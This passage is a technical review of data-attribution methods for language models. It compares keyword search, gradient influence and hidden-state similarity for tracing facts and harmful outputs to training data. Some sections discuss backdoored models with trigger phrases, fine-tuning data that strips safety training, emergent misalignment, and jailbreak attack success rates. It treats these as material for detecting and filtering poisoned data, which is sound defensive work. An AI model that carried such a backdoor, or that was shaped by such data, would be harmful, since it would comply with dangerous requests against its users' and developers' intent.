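The benchmark assumes that a model learns a fact from the sentences that state it. Park and colleagues tested this assumption. Their gradient method, TRAK, had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.42 on the benchmark, against 0.77 for BM25. But when they removed the examples each method ranked highest for 50 questions and fine-tuned the model again, accuracy on those questions fell by 34% for TRAK and 10% for BM25. Removing the sentences that state the facts lowered it by 12%.

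The methods did not all remove the same amount of data, however. Park and colleagues pooled the top 500 examples for each question, and the size of the pool depends on how much those lists overlap. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, found that it ranged from 4,800 to 18,200 examples in their own runs. They repeated the test with exactly 11,522 removals per method, which is the number of examples that state any of their 50 facts. The falls in accuracy are in percentage points:

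| Removed examples chosen by | Share of fact-stating examples removed | Fall on the 50 facts | Fall on similar facts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The benchmark's labels | 100% | 9 | 1.1 |
| BM25 | 76% | 15 | 2.4 |
| TRAK | 13% | 8 | 4.2 |
| EK-FAC | 17% | 30 | 10.9 |

Grosse and colleagues used EK-FAC to approximate the influence function. TRAK did much worse here than in the original test, which averaged ten models, while Yu and colleagues used one. With three retrainings each, the difference between BM25 and the benchmark's labels is within the noise, but EK-FAC's lead is larger than the noise.

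Removing the labelled sentences had surprisingly little effect. Retrained models answered 86% of the 50 questions correctly with nothing removed, and about 77% with every labelled sentence removed. One likely reason is that mT5's pretraining data already included all of Wikipedia. The model may have been close to the right answers before fine-tuning, which then mostly taught it how to give them. If so, the sentences labelled in the benchmark did not cause the model's answers for most of these facts.

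Park and colleagues suggest two other reasons. A model can combine facts, for instance by learning that the largest pyramid is in Giza and that Giza is in Egypt. It can also learn a pattern, so "A person from Bulgaria is Bulgarian" may help it answer that a person from Korea is Korean. The last column of the table, which covers other facts with the same relation, such as other people's birthplaces, supports the second idea. Removing the examples EK-FAC picked hurt results on those facts too, while results on facts with different relations changed by at most 4 points. So some of the examples EK-FAC finds teach the model how to answer a type of question.

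Neither retraining test included hidden-state similarity, so its score of 0.64 leaves open whether removing the sentences it finds would change anything.

### TrackStar and a full pretraining corpus

Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, moved fact tracing to pretraining. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the English part of C4, a collection of web text with 365 million passages and 160 billion tokens, and traced 5,415 facts through all of it. A typical prompt was "Carleton College is located in the following country:".

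The TrackStar method ranks passages by the cosine between gradients, after three adjustments. It divides each entry of a gradient by that entry's typical size, so that a few large entries don't dominate. It then compresses the gradient to 65,536 numbers with a random projection. Finally, it shrinks the directions that all the factual prompts share, because otherwise the top results tend to match the wording of the prompt. Even compressed, the stored gradients took up 87 terabytes.

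Chang and colleagues compared TrackStar with BM25 and with Gecko, a separate text-embedding model used for nearest-neighbour lookup. To check whether the retrieved passages stated the fact, they used a language model trained to judge whether one text supports another. They measured influence by training the finished model for one more step on each of the top ten passages separately and averaging the changes in the probability of the correct answer.

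| Method | Mean reciprocal rank | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Change in the answer's probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | 0.687 | 84.5% | +0.83% |
| Gecko | 0.636 | 82.6% | +0.54% |
| TrackStar | 0.338 | 51.5% | +2.11% |

BM25 and Gecko are much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state the fact, but TrackStar's passages raise the model's probability of stating it more than twice as much. In a smaller test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, TrackStar's choices also raised the probability more, by 0.90%, compared with 0.52% for the sentences labelled as stating the fact.

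The retrieved passages help explain this. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but TrackStar's top result was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may have guessed from the name. The top passage for a question about a Dutch writer's native language gave his birthplace as Amsterdam, which makes Dutch a good guess without stating it. Passages that merely mention the answer can also help, by making the model more likely to produce that word, and 62% of TrackStar's results contained at least part of the answer. Some results were noise, such as the podcast listing that ranked first for the question of where Cadillac was founded.

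Tracing by gradients can also miss the source of a fact that the model knows well. If the model learned early in training that Munich is in Germany, by the end it predicts this with confidence, and a passage stating the fact produces almost no gradient. The passage will score low even if it helped teach the model the fact.

This is a weakness of the influence measure as well as of TrackStar. Taking one extra training step on a passage at the end of training shows how it would affect the finished model, which may differ from its effect when the model first trained on it. The measure also favours TrackStar, because the effect of one small step is roughly a dot product of gradients, and TrackStar ranks passages by something close to that. The case for distinguishing passages that state a fact from those that cause the model to output it therefore rests more on the retraining tests with mT5,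 which are far smaller but do remove data.

Chang and colleagues also found that TRAK's mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.401 with 300 wrong candidates per fact to 0.001 with 19.6 million, so success on a shortlist is weak evidence of success on a whole corpus. More encouragingly, they found that the documents TrackStar ranked highest stated the fact more often as models grew and trained for longer.

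### Invented facts

If the facts are invented, a model cannot have learned them in its original pretraining. In *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) had language models write 3,537 encyclopedia articles about things that don't exist, then continued pretraining nine models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, on the articles. Each article came with five short questions, which the models did not see in training.

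The collection also contains paraphrases of each article, which count as correct sources, and "anti-documents", which keep the topic and much of the wording but delete or change the facts that answer the questions. A method that only detects the topic will rank the anti-documents highly. Li and colleagues asked each question plainly and in four other ways: with words swapped according to a code, inside a role-play, surrounded by irrelevant text, and indirectly, which may require several steps of reasoning.

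One method, SteerFuse, represents each document as the average of its hidden states at one layer. It represents the response using the model's final matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token, by adding up the rows for the response's tokens. A hidden state that points along a token's row makes that token more likely, so the cosine between the two vectors roughly estimates whether pushing the model's hidden state towards the document's vector would make the response more likely. SteerFuse then combines this score with ordinary text similarity from a separate embedding model.

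Across all models and question types, a correct source appeared in SteerFuse's top ten 42.3% of the time, compared with 37.3% for the best of eleven retrieval baselines. On plain questions the figures were 69.2% and 55.7%. The hidden states contributed little to these results. Combining their similarity score with the text similarity score gained only 2.0 points over the better of the two alone, and Li and colleagues attribute about 96% of the benefit of combining them to text similarity. The hidden states helped more on questions in code, adding about 7.5 points, but SteerFuse still did worse there than the best baseline.

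A second method, trained on known pairs of responses and sources, reached 52.2%. It uses hidden states and text embeddings, and learns from the anti-documents which resemblances to ignore. An investigator would need many outputs with known sources to train it. Li and colleagues also did not run a retraining test, and they warn that a high rank does not definitively show that a document caused the output.

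The eleven baselines did not include BM25. The closest was MinHash, which estimates the fraction of short word sequences that two texts share. That fraction is tiny between a one-line answer and any whole article, including the correct one, so MinHash's score of about 0.1% on the two largest models doesn't show how well BM25 would have done.

### Why benchmarks disagree about BM25

BM25 beats gradient methods on the real facts of Akyürek and colleagues and on C4, but trails them on the benchmark in *DATE-LM* (2025). Jiao, Pan and colleagues paraphrased that benchmark's data to break the overlap in wording, which they thought earlier tests rewarded. Yu and colleagues point out that these benchmarks also differ in their training data, queries and tasks, so comparing them cannot establish whether shared wording, the apparent explanation, is the cause.

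Their own benchmark changes one property at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on invented functions that always return the same value. Each function had between 1 and 50 documents describing it. In some versions they added a distractor for every document, a single line with the same form as the test question but about another function. A separate task taught rules for sorting objects into two queues. The table shows the average share of the correct documents that each method ranked at the top, where a random ranking would get 0.01 or 0.02:

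| Method | Functions | Functions with distractors | Sorting rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Hidden-state similarity | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| EK-FAC with both changes below | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |

BM25 does well because each function has a unique name that appears in both the question and the right documents. Yu and colleagues show that it still does well with repetition and distractors, but they never remove the shared name, so they don't test how well it does when names are paraphrased.

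Hidden-state similarity fails badly, ranking the distractors above the correct documents almost every time because the distractors look like the question. This version of the method, RepSim, represents each document by its last-token vector, which may depend heavily on how the document ends. Akyürek and colleagues averaged over tokens instead and got much better results on their own set of invented facts, so the low scores may not apply to every version.

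The gradient methods had a problem that Yu and colleagues could partly fix. The usual training loss for a token is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives it. They replaced this with the negative log-odds, −log(p / (1 − p)). The two gradients are related by

∇(−log p) = (1 − p) ∇(−log(p / (1 − p)))

A model that has learned a fact well may give the token that states it a probability of 0.99, and give an unimportant token a probability of 0.2. The usual loss multiplies the first token's gradient by 0.01 and the second's by 0.8, so the token that states the fact contributes very little. Using log-odds instead removes this factor. The other change is to score a document by its ten highest-scoring tokens, so that a long document can still score highly because of one important sentence.

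Together the changes also raised EK-FAC's result in the retraining test from 30 points to 46. Log-odds alone raised TRAK's from 8 to 40. So part of the apparent conflict between finding the right documents and finding the influential ones came from badly designed gradient scores. But even the improved EK-FAC removed only 28% of the sentences that state the 50 facts, so on real facts, finding the influential documents is still very different from finding the ones that state the fact.

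### OLMoTrace and exact text

Another approach is to search for copied text instead of estimating influence. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that does this for OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI whose training data is all public. The tool searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, in about 4.5 seconds per response.

OLMoTrace is fast because it uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. Looking up a phrase is then like finding a word in a dictionary. OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of the response that occur word for word in the training data and keeps those with the least common words. It fetches up to ten documents for each and sorts them with BM25. The user sees the matching phrases highlighted, with the documents alongside.

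In one example, OLMo wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and the tool showed training documents containing the same words. For most pretraining documents, users can also find the address of the original web page and judge whether to trust it. Liu and colleagues caution that users should not treat the documents as causes of the output, or even as evidence or citations for it. A document can contain a matching phrase and then deny the claim.

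Exact matching works poorly when wording changes slightly. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Every new name breaks a match, leaving only short fragments that many programs share. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace performed much worse than another tracing method.

*InfiniSearch* (Ruckdeschel, Bogers and Rogers, 2026) keeps the fast index but first uses a language model to suggest related terms, so that a search for "vicarious trauma" also looks for "compassion fatigue". On a standard search benchmark, this raised the share of relevant documents containing at least one search term from 70% to 85%. However, the terms matched 3.8 million documents per query, although only about 228 were relevant. InfiniSearch therefore uses more specific combinations of terms to cut the list to tens of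 thousands before comparing embeddings. This makes similarity search practical on a corpus of trillions of tokens, but it misses any source that the keywords miss.

### Statements that no document contains

If a model makes a false or dangerous statement that appears nowhere in its training data, a nearest-neighbour lookup will still return documents, because some are always closest. An investigator has to read the top results, or have another model check them, to learn whether any of them makes the claim. Finding none is only moderate evidence that the corpus doesn't contain the claim. Even for true facts, BM25's top ten results on C4 had no supporting passage about 15% of the time.

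Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to trace 1,592 of their model's answers that had been marked wrong. For 28.5% of them, at least one of the top ten passages supported the answer. Many of these answers turned out to be correct. For example, the model called Ricky Gervais an actor when the answer key said comedian. For the other 71.5%, most of the passages matched only part of the question or answer, which suggests that the model was guessing from partial information.

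One such error was the claim that something called "Présent" is in English, when the correct answer was French. The top results included a web page that repeats "Sorry, this entry is only available in Deutsch, English and All Languages". Nothing on that page is false, so a search for misinformation would miss it. If the page contributed to the error, it did so by making "English" a likely answer to any question about languages, and thousands of other pages could have the same effect.

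Exact matching has the same difficulty with conclusions. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) ran OLMoTrace on moral judgements by a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model. Of the words that matched training text, 86% were in the model's reasoning and about 1% in its decision. A decision is short, so it has few words to match, but the tool still traced mainly the surrounding language and provided almost no information about the decision.

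As in the pyramid example, the steps behind a piece of dangerous knowledge can be spread across different documents, each harmless on its own. A search for the conclusion may then find nothing, while searches for the separate steps could find all of them if the investigator can guess what they were. The results for indirect questions in *DataDignity* suggest that this is hard. Each answer had a source, but the best method ranked it in the top ten only 17.7% of the time.

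Gradient methods can suggest fragments that a text search would miss, but showing that the model needed them would require retraining it without the whole group. The tests by Park and colleagues and by Yu and colleagues used only correct answers with known sources. Even there, deleting every sentence that stated the facts left most of the answers intact. A developer who deletes the documents that state a dangerous fact should therefore still test whether the retrained model can produce it.

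## Finding harmful examples in a fine-tuning set by hidden-state similarity

A few harmful examples in a fine-tuning set can undo a chat model's safety training. In *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, Li and colleagues tested whether attribution methods could trace a harmful output back to such examples. They took 20 harmful requests from a public collection and had a small model with no safety training answer them. They mixed these examples with 20, 60 or 230 harmless ones from Alpaca, then fine-tuned Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, two chat models that normally refuse harmful requests, on the mixed data. To save computation, they used LoRA, which trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones fixed.

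Before fine-tuning, Llama complied with 0.24% of the other harmful requests in the collection. It complied with 90.5% after training on the mixture with 230 harmless examples, and with 0.48% after training on harmless examples alone.

Each method then ranked the training examples for each harmful query. Li and colleagues recorded how often the top result was harmful and what share of the top 20 were harmful. The table gives the results for the mixture with 230 harmless examples. LiSSA and DataInf approximate the influence function, and the gradient dot product is the same formula without the Hessian.

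| Method | Llama: top result harmful | Llama: share of top 20 | Mistral: top result harmful | Mistral: share of top 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random order | 8% | 8% | 8% | 8% |
| Gradient dot product | 0.1% | 13.4% | 21.2% | 10.7% |
| LiSSA | 0.3% | 14.3% | 21.2% | 10.8% |
| DataInf | 7.3% | 13.6% | 10.0% | 10.1% |
| Hidden-state similarity | 97.7% | 51.3% | 96.0% | 16.1% |

Hidden-state similarity almost always ranked a harmful example first, but it was much worse at finding the rest. The 20 examples it ranked highest included about ten harmful ones on Llama and only about three on Mistral. A developer who deleted the top 20 for one query on Mistral would leave about 17 harmful examples in the data and remove about 17 harmless ones. Pooling the results of many queries would help only if different queries returned different harmful examples.

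On Llama, two of the gradient methods ranked a harmful example first far less often than a random order would, so they must have favoured particular harmless examples. For one harmful query, both returned an explanation of linear regression. A few examples with very long gradients could produce this pattern, as long vectors did in the tests by Hanawa and colleagues.

When half the examples are harmful, the gradient methods' top result is harmful more often, between 82% and 95% of the time, but a random order would already reach 50%. On Mistral, only 42% to 52% of their top 20 results were harmful, which is no better than chance.

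### Classes and backdoors

Li and colleagues ran two more recovery tests. One used three datasets of 1,000 examples each: sentences in five classes of emotion, grammatical transformations in ten classes, and arithmetic problems in ten classes. They counted a training example as influential if it belonged to the same class as the query.

Hidden-state similarity ranked an example of the right class first for 88.5% of the emotion queries on Llama and 92.2% on Mistral, and for all the grammar and arithmetic queries. The gradient methods did so for 27% to 44% of the emotion queries and 14% to 54% of the grammar queries, but for 94% to 99% of the arithmetic queries.

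The other test used backdoored models, which behave normally unless a prompt contains a trigger phrase that makes them comply with harmful requests. Li and colleagues added triggers to the ends of training instructions and checked whether each method returned examples with the same trigger as the query. The gradient methods were right 72% to 82% of the time with one trigger in the data, but only 16% to 43% of the time with five. Hidden-state similarity still scored 100% on Llama and 95.7% on Mistral with five triggers. However, the query and the correct examples contain the same trigger phrase word for word, so a keyword search, which Li and colleagues did not test, might have done just as well.

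### Whether the label measures influence

All these tests define the influential examples by category, whether harmfulness, class or trigger. Texts of the same category tend to have similar hidden states, which gives a similarity score an advantage from the start. The harmful examples were also alike in other ways, since they all came from one collection of requests and one small model wrote the answers. In the case Li and colleagues show, the query and the top result even share a layout and some stock phrases. The high scores therefore show that hidden states sort these texts well by kind, but not that the top examples caused the output.

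Llama kept refusing when trained on harmless examples alone but not when trained on the mixture, which is good evidence that the harmful examples as a set caused the change. That evidence comes from training different models, and the similarity scores add nothing to it. It also doesn't show which of the 20 harmful examples mattered for a given output. It may be that no single example did, because the other 19 could have taught the model the same thing.

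Li and colleagues also tested each method at several points during fine-tuning. Hidden-state similarity was accurate throughout, while the gradient methods were erratic. They count this in favour of hidden states, but we would also expect steady accuracy from a score that reflects the text's topic and depends little on what the model has learned from the text.

In other datasets, an example can be similar in topic to a harmful output without having helped cause it. For instance, an example in which an assistant refuses a harmful request is close in topic to a harmful output but teaches the opposite behaviour. Li and colleagues drew their harmless examples at random from general instructions, so their data contained few such decoys. Yu and colleagues did include decoys in their tests, and hidden-state similarity ranked them above the correct documents.

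Li and colleagues ran one retraining test, using the class datasets. For each method, they collected the examples it ranked highest for the queries, fine-tuned a new model on those alone, and measured its accuracy. On emotions and grammar, models trained on examples chosen by hidden-state similarity were more accurate than those trained on examples chosen by gradients. On arithmetic, every method's selection worked about as well as the full dataset.

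This is better evidence than the labels because it shows that the chosen examples are useful for training, but it doesn't show that the original model's answers depended on them. A method that returned the same few examples for most queries would produce a small, repetitive training set, and a model trained on it could do badly even if those examples were influential. Li and colleagues did not run a removal-and-retraining test on the harmful data.

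### Three explanations for the influence functions' failure

Li and colleagues attribute the poor results of influence functions to errors in approximating the inverse Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning has converged, and a mismatch between parameters and behaviour.

Li and colleagues argue that the Hessian, H, of a large fine-tuned model has low rank, meaning that the loss curves in only a few of the many possible directions. In a direction with no curvature, the damped inverse (H + λI)⁻¹ equals 1/λ, where λ is the damping constant and I is the identity matrix. They conclude that the full inverse is close to I/λ. This would make the influence function little more than a gradient dot product, and would explain why the methods with and without a Hessian got such similar scores.

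The conclusion doesn't hold in directions where the loss curves. With λ = 0.1 and a curvature of 10, the damped inverse is 1/10.1, or about 0.1, whereas 1/λ is 10, so the Hessian reduces that direction's weight about a hundredfold. Training gradients tend to lie in these directions, so the correction can matter a great deal even if the Hessian has low rank. The scores may instead be similar because LiSSA and DataInf are crude approximations. EK-FAC, a different approximation, far outperformed TRAK in the retraining tests by Yu and colleagues.

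Convergence is a problem because the formula assumes training has reached a minimum of the loss. Li and colleagues found that DataInf's accuracy rose and fell with that of the plain gradient product during fine-tuning, which suggests that both depended on the same unstable gradients.

They think the most fundamental problem is that the distance a model's parameters move doesn't reliably show how much its behaviour has changed. Fine-tuning Llama on harmless data moved its parameters a distance of 0.13 and hardly changed its compliance with harmful requests. Fine-tuning it on harmful data moved them the same distance but raised compliance by 91 percentage points. The model trained on a mixture of the two datasets was 0.16 away from both other models, although it behaved almost exactly like the one trained on harmful data.

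These numbers show that the distance between two models is a poor measure of how differently they behave. But the influence function multiplies the estimated parameter change by the gradient of the query's loss, so two changes of equal length get different scores if only one makes the output more likely. Loss is still an imperfect measure of behaviour, but this is a weaker objection than the one Li and colleagues make.

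### Representation gradient tracing

The same team later combined hidden states with gradients in a method called representation gradient tracing, or RepT (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, *Where Did It Go Wrong?*). RepT uses the gradient of the loss with respect to a hidden state instead of the model's parameters. This gradient shows how the hidden state would have to change to make the response more likely, and it has only as many entries as the hidden state, usually a few thousand.

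RepT works as follows:

1. Run a small set of examples through the model and measure how similar each layer's representations are to those of the layer before. Choose the layer where this similarity is lowest, or the last layer if there is no single lowest point.
2. For each training example, store the hidden state at the last token of the prompt.
3. Also store the gradient with respect to the hidden state at the first token of the response.
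4. Join the two vectors end to end to make a signature for the example.
5. Do the same for the harmful output, and rank the training examples by the cosine between signatures.

The hidden state at the end of the prompt cannot depend on the response, because the model processes tokens from left to right. The hidden-state half is therefore the same whether a harmful request is followed by a refusal or by compliance, and only the gradient half can distinguish the two cases.

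RepT can also identify specific words in a training example. Once the investigator has found a suspicious example, RepT scales the gradients at each token of the example's response to the same length, then compares each one with the summed gradients of the harmful output. The tokens whose gradients match best get the highest scores.

The RepT team tested the method on three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, planting harmful or backdoored examples among many more harmless ones. The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every planted example ranks above every harmless one. LESS, which compares gradients by cosine similarity, did best of the six gradient methods on most of these tests.

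| Model | Harmful data: RepT | Harmful data: LESS | Backdoors: RepT | Backdoors: LESS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-2-7B | 1.000 | 0.591 | 1.000 | 0.087 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.997 | 0.728 | 1.000 | 0.113 |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.000 | 0.642 | 1.000 | 0.048 |

In the earlier results, hidden-state similarity found one harmful example but missed many of the others. RepT fixes this weakness. On Llama-2-7B, 98.8% of the 250 examples RepT ranked highest were harmful, compared with 24% for LESS.

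However, all six baselines were gradient methods. None used hidden-state similarity alone, so the results don't show how much the gradient half contributes. It could be very little, because the formula joins the two vectors without rescaling them, and the longer one dominates the cosine. If the hidden state had length 50 and the gradient length 0.5, the gradients could shift the score by only about 0.0001.

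The test also keeps the category labels. Its clean data consists of general instructions, so RepT did not have to separate harmful answers from refusals of similar requests, the task where the gradient half should be most useful. The planted data changed the models, raising the success rate of harmful requests on Llama-2-7B from 0.5% to 100%, but this is again evidence about the whole planted group and not about RepT's ranking within it.

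### Removing the harmless part of a harmful text

Most of a harmful response is ordinary text, such as connecting words, polite phrases and true background facts, and only a few passages make it dangerous. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, identify this as a reason attribution from harmful outputs often works badly. The gradient of a response is the sum of its tokens' gradients. They found that unsafe tokens have stronger gradients individually, but the ordinary tokens outweigh them in the sum.

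Suppose a response has 100 tokens. Five are unsafe, each with a gradient of length 4 in the same direction, and 95 are ordinary, each with a gradient of length 1 in a perpendicular direction. The unsafe gradients add up to a length of 20 and the ordinary ones to 95, so the total has a cosine of 0.21 with the unsafe direction and 0.98 with the ordinary one. A harmless training example in the ordinary direction would therefore outrank a harmful one in the unsafe direction. Removing the ordinary part from the total before comparing would reverse the order.

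Pan and colleagues' original method, DABUF, dealt with this by changing the query. In place of the model's long outputs, it uses harmful examples from the training set itself:

1. A moderation classifier, a model that labels text as safe or unsafe, screens the whole training set.
2. People check the flagged examples and keep the ones that really are unsafe. In these experiments, the classifier flagged far fewer than 200 of more than 40,000 examples.
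3. DABUF adds up the gradients of the confirmed examples and compresses the result to 8,192 numbers.
4. It ranks every training example by the cosine between its own compressed gradient and that total.
5. The developer removes the highest-ranked examples and retrains.

For short outputs, such as those in a test of gender bias, DABUF skips the screening and uses the outputs directly.

Their main test was harder than finding 20 harmful examples among 230 harmless ones. It combined 41,573 harmless conversations with 97 unsafe ones, about 0.2% of the total. It also included 127 conversations in which an assistant responds safely to an unsafe prompt. These cover the same topics as the unsafe conversations, so a method that only detects the topic would flag both.

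DABUF beat the best existing detectors by up to 7.5% on jailbreak data and 44.1% on gender bias, measured by the area under the precision-recall curve. Models retrained on the filtered data were also safer. But in the jailbreak test, DABUF searches for training examples that resemble other training examples a person has already confirmed as unsafe, rather than examples that resemble a model's output. It therefore works more like an extension of the classifier than like tracing an output to its source.

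*Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation*, the version of the work presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, also changes the vectors. Its method, denoised representation attribution, works with either hidden states or gradients. Before comparing a training example with a known unsafe text, it reduces the noise that neutral tokens add to both representations. This significantly improved detection of jailbreak data and gender bias, and outperformed methods that were mostly moderation classifiers.

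Averaged hidden states suffer from this dilution too, though last-token hidden states avoid the averaging.

Dilution may also explain some of the poor results for influence functions. In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues also found that standard influence functions were ineffective at finding harmful training records, so they scored individual tokens. Yu and colleagues' improvement, scoring a document by its ten highest-scoring tokens, follows the same reasoning. If dilution did contribute, the gradient methods failed in these tests partly because researchers summed gradients over whole responses, and not because gradients lack the information.

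### The case for gradients

In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) apply gradients to data whose harmfulness is hard to see in the text. They describe earlier work in which researchers chose 100 examples whose gradients pointed towards harmful examples and away from safe ones. Fine-tuning on these raised the success rate of attacks to over 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. The chosen examples contained no harmful content and were disproportionately lists, bullet points and maths questions.

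One test uses emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, makes a model behave harmfully on unrelated topics. The researchers took two models that others had fine-tuned on insecure code, one Qwen and one Mistral, and collected clearly harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. They then scored 6,000 examples of insecure code and 6,000 closely matched examples of secure code by how similar their gradients were to those of the harmful answers.

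A randomly chosen insecure example scored higher than a randomly chosen secure one 86.5% of the time on Mistral and 60.4% of the time on Qwen, where chance is 50%. Before the models had trained on insecure code, the figures were 43.1% on Mistral and 55.2% on Qwen. The change on Qwen is small. The large change on Mistral is good evidence that the score reflects something the model learned, because the code was the same both times.

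The signal also depends on which model wrote the harmful answers. With Qwen's gradients and Mistral's answers, the figure fell to 24.7%. The secure code usually scored higher, so an investigator using this combination would have blamed the wrong data. The test still uses a category label, but earlier experiments support that label because models trained on the secure code did not become misaligned.

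In their other test, Reddy and colleagues scored all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a popular fine-tuning dataset, by gradient similarity to 43,469 unsafe responses. They removed the top 20% and trained four models on the rest. To reduce the computation needed for scoring, they calculated gradients only for the last four blocks of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and compressed each layer's gradient to 64 numbers. Processing the whole dataset took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs.

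The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that succeeded under GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string of tokens to the request. Each figure is an average over three training runs. The LLM judge is a separate language model that scored the safety of each example's text against a written rubric.

| Training data | Qwen 3 1.7B | Llama 3.2 1B | Olmo 2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
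| All of Tulu 3 | 47.7 | 38.0 | 48.3 | 11.7 |
| Random 20% removed | 52.0 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 9.7 |
| LLM judge's worst 20% removed | 47.3 | 39.0 | 46.3 | 8.7 |
| Top 20% by gradient similarity removed | 37.0 | 30.3 | 41.3 | 7.0 |

Removing data by gradient similarity made every model safer than removing the same amount at random. It also lowered the success rate of a second attack, which builds up to a harmful request over several turns, by 3 to 7 percentage points compared with training on everything. The models' general abilities changed little, but most attacks that worked before filtering still worked afterwards. The hidden-state results include no comparable evidence.

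Removing more data did not always help. On Llama 3.2 1B, the success rate fell steadily to 30.3% as the removed share rose to 20%, then went back up to 39.0% when Reddy and colleagues removed 40%. They suggest that filtering eventually removes examples that support safety. Even at 20%, filtering removed about 40% of two subsets of safety training data, including some plain refusals of harmful requests. Gradient similarity, too, can flag examples that have a harmful topic but no harmful effect.

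Jiao and colleagues also retrained models after removing the 30 training examples that a method ranked as most unsafe. In one version of their task, removing the examples chosen by LESS improved safety more than removing those chosen by a moderation classifier.

Both studies show that gradients can work better than filters that judge only a text's content, but neither retraining comparison includes hidden-state similarity. Hidden states may carry some of the same information as gradients. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) looks for the layers that matter most for safety by scaling their parameters and observing how the model's safety behaviour changes. It then ranks training examples by how their representations in those layers compare with those of safe and unsafe examples. The harmless-looking examples it identified as weakening safety were closer to the unsafe ones. Measuring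 only the cosine similarity to one harmful output in the final layer may therefore understate how well hidden states can identify harmful training examples.

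## Twelve attribution methods compared on the same data

Hidden-state similarity, gradients and keyword search each do well on some tests and badly on others, which raises the question of how often they pick the same training examples. Schoenegger and Roth compared twelve methods directly by having each one score the same documents. They sorted the methods into four families by the information each one uses:

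| Family | Methods |
| --- | --- |
| Gradients | Raw gradients; gradients scaled to the same length; gradients adjusted for the Adam optimiser; gradients adjusted by the inverse Hessian, as in influence functions |
| Internal states | Last-token hidden state (RepSim); average of the final layer's hidden states; a summary of how strongly the model's tokens draw on one another |
| Text embeddings | Two separate embedding models with 8 billion parameters each |
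| Word overlap | BM25; TF-IDF; Jaccard similarity, the share of two texts' distinct words that appear in both |

The comparison used seven base models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Each was fine-tuned separately on five datasets, giving 35 models in total. The datasets were general instructions, maths, code, reading comprehension and a fact-tracing benchmark. For each of the 35 models, every method scored 1,000 random training documents.

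### Three measures of agreement

Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the vectors behind two methods. For each method, subtract the average vector and then take the dot product of every pair of documents, which gives a table of similarities. If K and L are the two tables, each written out as one long vector, then

CKA = (K · L) / (‖K‖ ‖L‖)

This is the cosine between the tables. It is high when two methods represent the same pairs of documents as similar, even if one uses 900 numbers per document and the other uses millions.

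For each query, both methods rank all 1,000 documents by score, and Spearman's rank correlation measures how well the two rankings match.

For pairwise prediction, Schoenegger and Roth drew 2,000 random pairs of documents per query. They fitted a logistic regression on 80% of the pairs, using the difference between method A's scores for the two documents to predict which one method B scores higher. They then measured its accuracy on the remaining pairs, where random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

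Pairwise prediction and rank correlation are closely related. The regression has one weight and no intercept, so it can only learn whether to follow A's order or reverse it. Kendall's rank correlation is the share of pairs on which A and B agree minus the share on which they disagree. If they agree on 75% of pairs, the correlation is 0.5 and the accuracy is about 0.75. If they agree on 25%, the correlation is −0.5, but the accuracy is still about 0.75.

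### Agreement within and across families

The methods mostly clustered by family, and the clusters were stable across models and datasets. The rank correlation between gradient methods and text embeddings was negligible. Only methods in the same family predicted each other's pairwise choices with accuracy consistently above 0.75. Across families, accuracy exceeded 0.65 only between word overlap and text embeddings. Hidden-state similarity is therefore a poor predictor of the choices made by a gradient method or a separate embedding model.

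Agreement within a family could be weak too. On the general instruction data, the accuracy between Adam-adjusted and Hessian-adjusted gradients was only 0.56. Only the two embedding models produced full rankings that agreed well.

The Hessian-adjusted method had high pairwise accuracy with the plain gradient methods overall, but a negligible average rank correlation. Schoenegger and Roth take this to mean that the methods agree on the relative importance of documents but not on the full ranking. Because the regression can reverse an order, it seems more likely that the methods agree on some queries and give nearly opposite orders on others, so the correlations cancel out when averaged. A developer using one method in place of the other would then have to know, for each query, whether to reverse the ranking.

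### Shortlisting with a cheap method

A developer can save computation by using a fast method to choose a shortlist of training examples and then running a slower method only on those. Schoenegger and Roth advise taking both methods from the same family. Their advice counts against using hidden-state similarity to choose candidates for an influence function. However, random pairs are not an ideal test of shortlisting, because a shortlist only has to contain the most influential examples, in any order.

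Guo, Rajani and colleagues (2020) tested this combination in *FastIF*. They fine-tuned BERT on about 390,000 sentence pairs to predict whether one sentence follows from the other. They then checked how many of the examples with the highest estimated influence were among the query's nearest neighbours in the model's final representation. The 50,000 nearest neighbours included close to 60% of them, compared with about 15% for a random selection of the same size. The 5,000 nearest included 20%, compared with 1.5% for a random selection.

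Nearest neighbours find the most influential examples much better than chance, but a shortlist of about an eighth of the data still missed some 40% of them. Guo and colleagues got their largest speed-up, about 80 times, with a shortlist of only 1,000, which must miss at least as many as the shortlist of 5,000.

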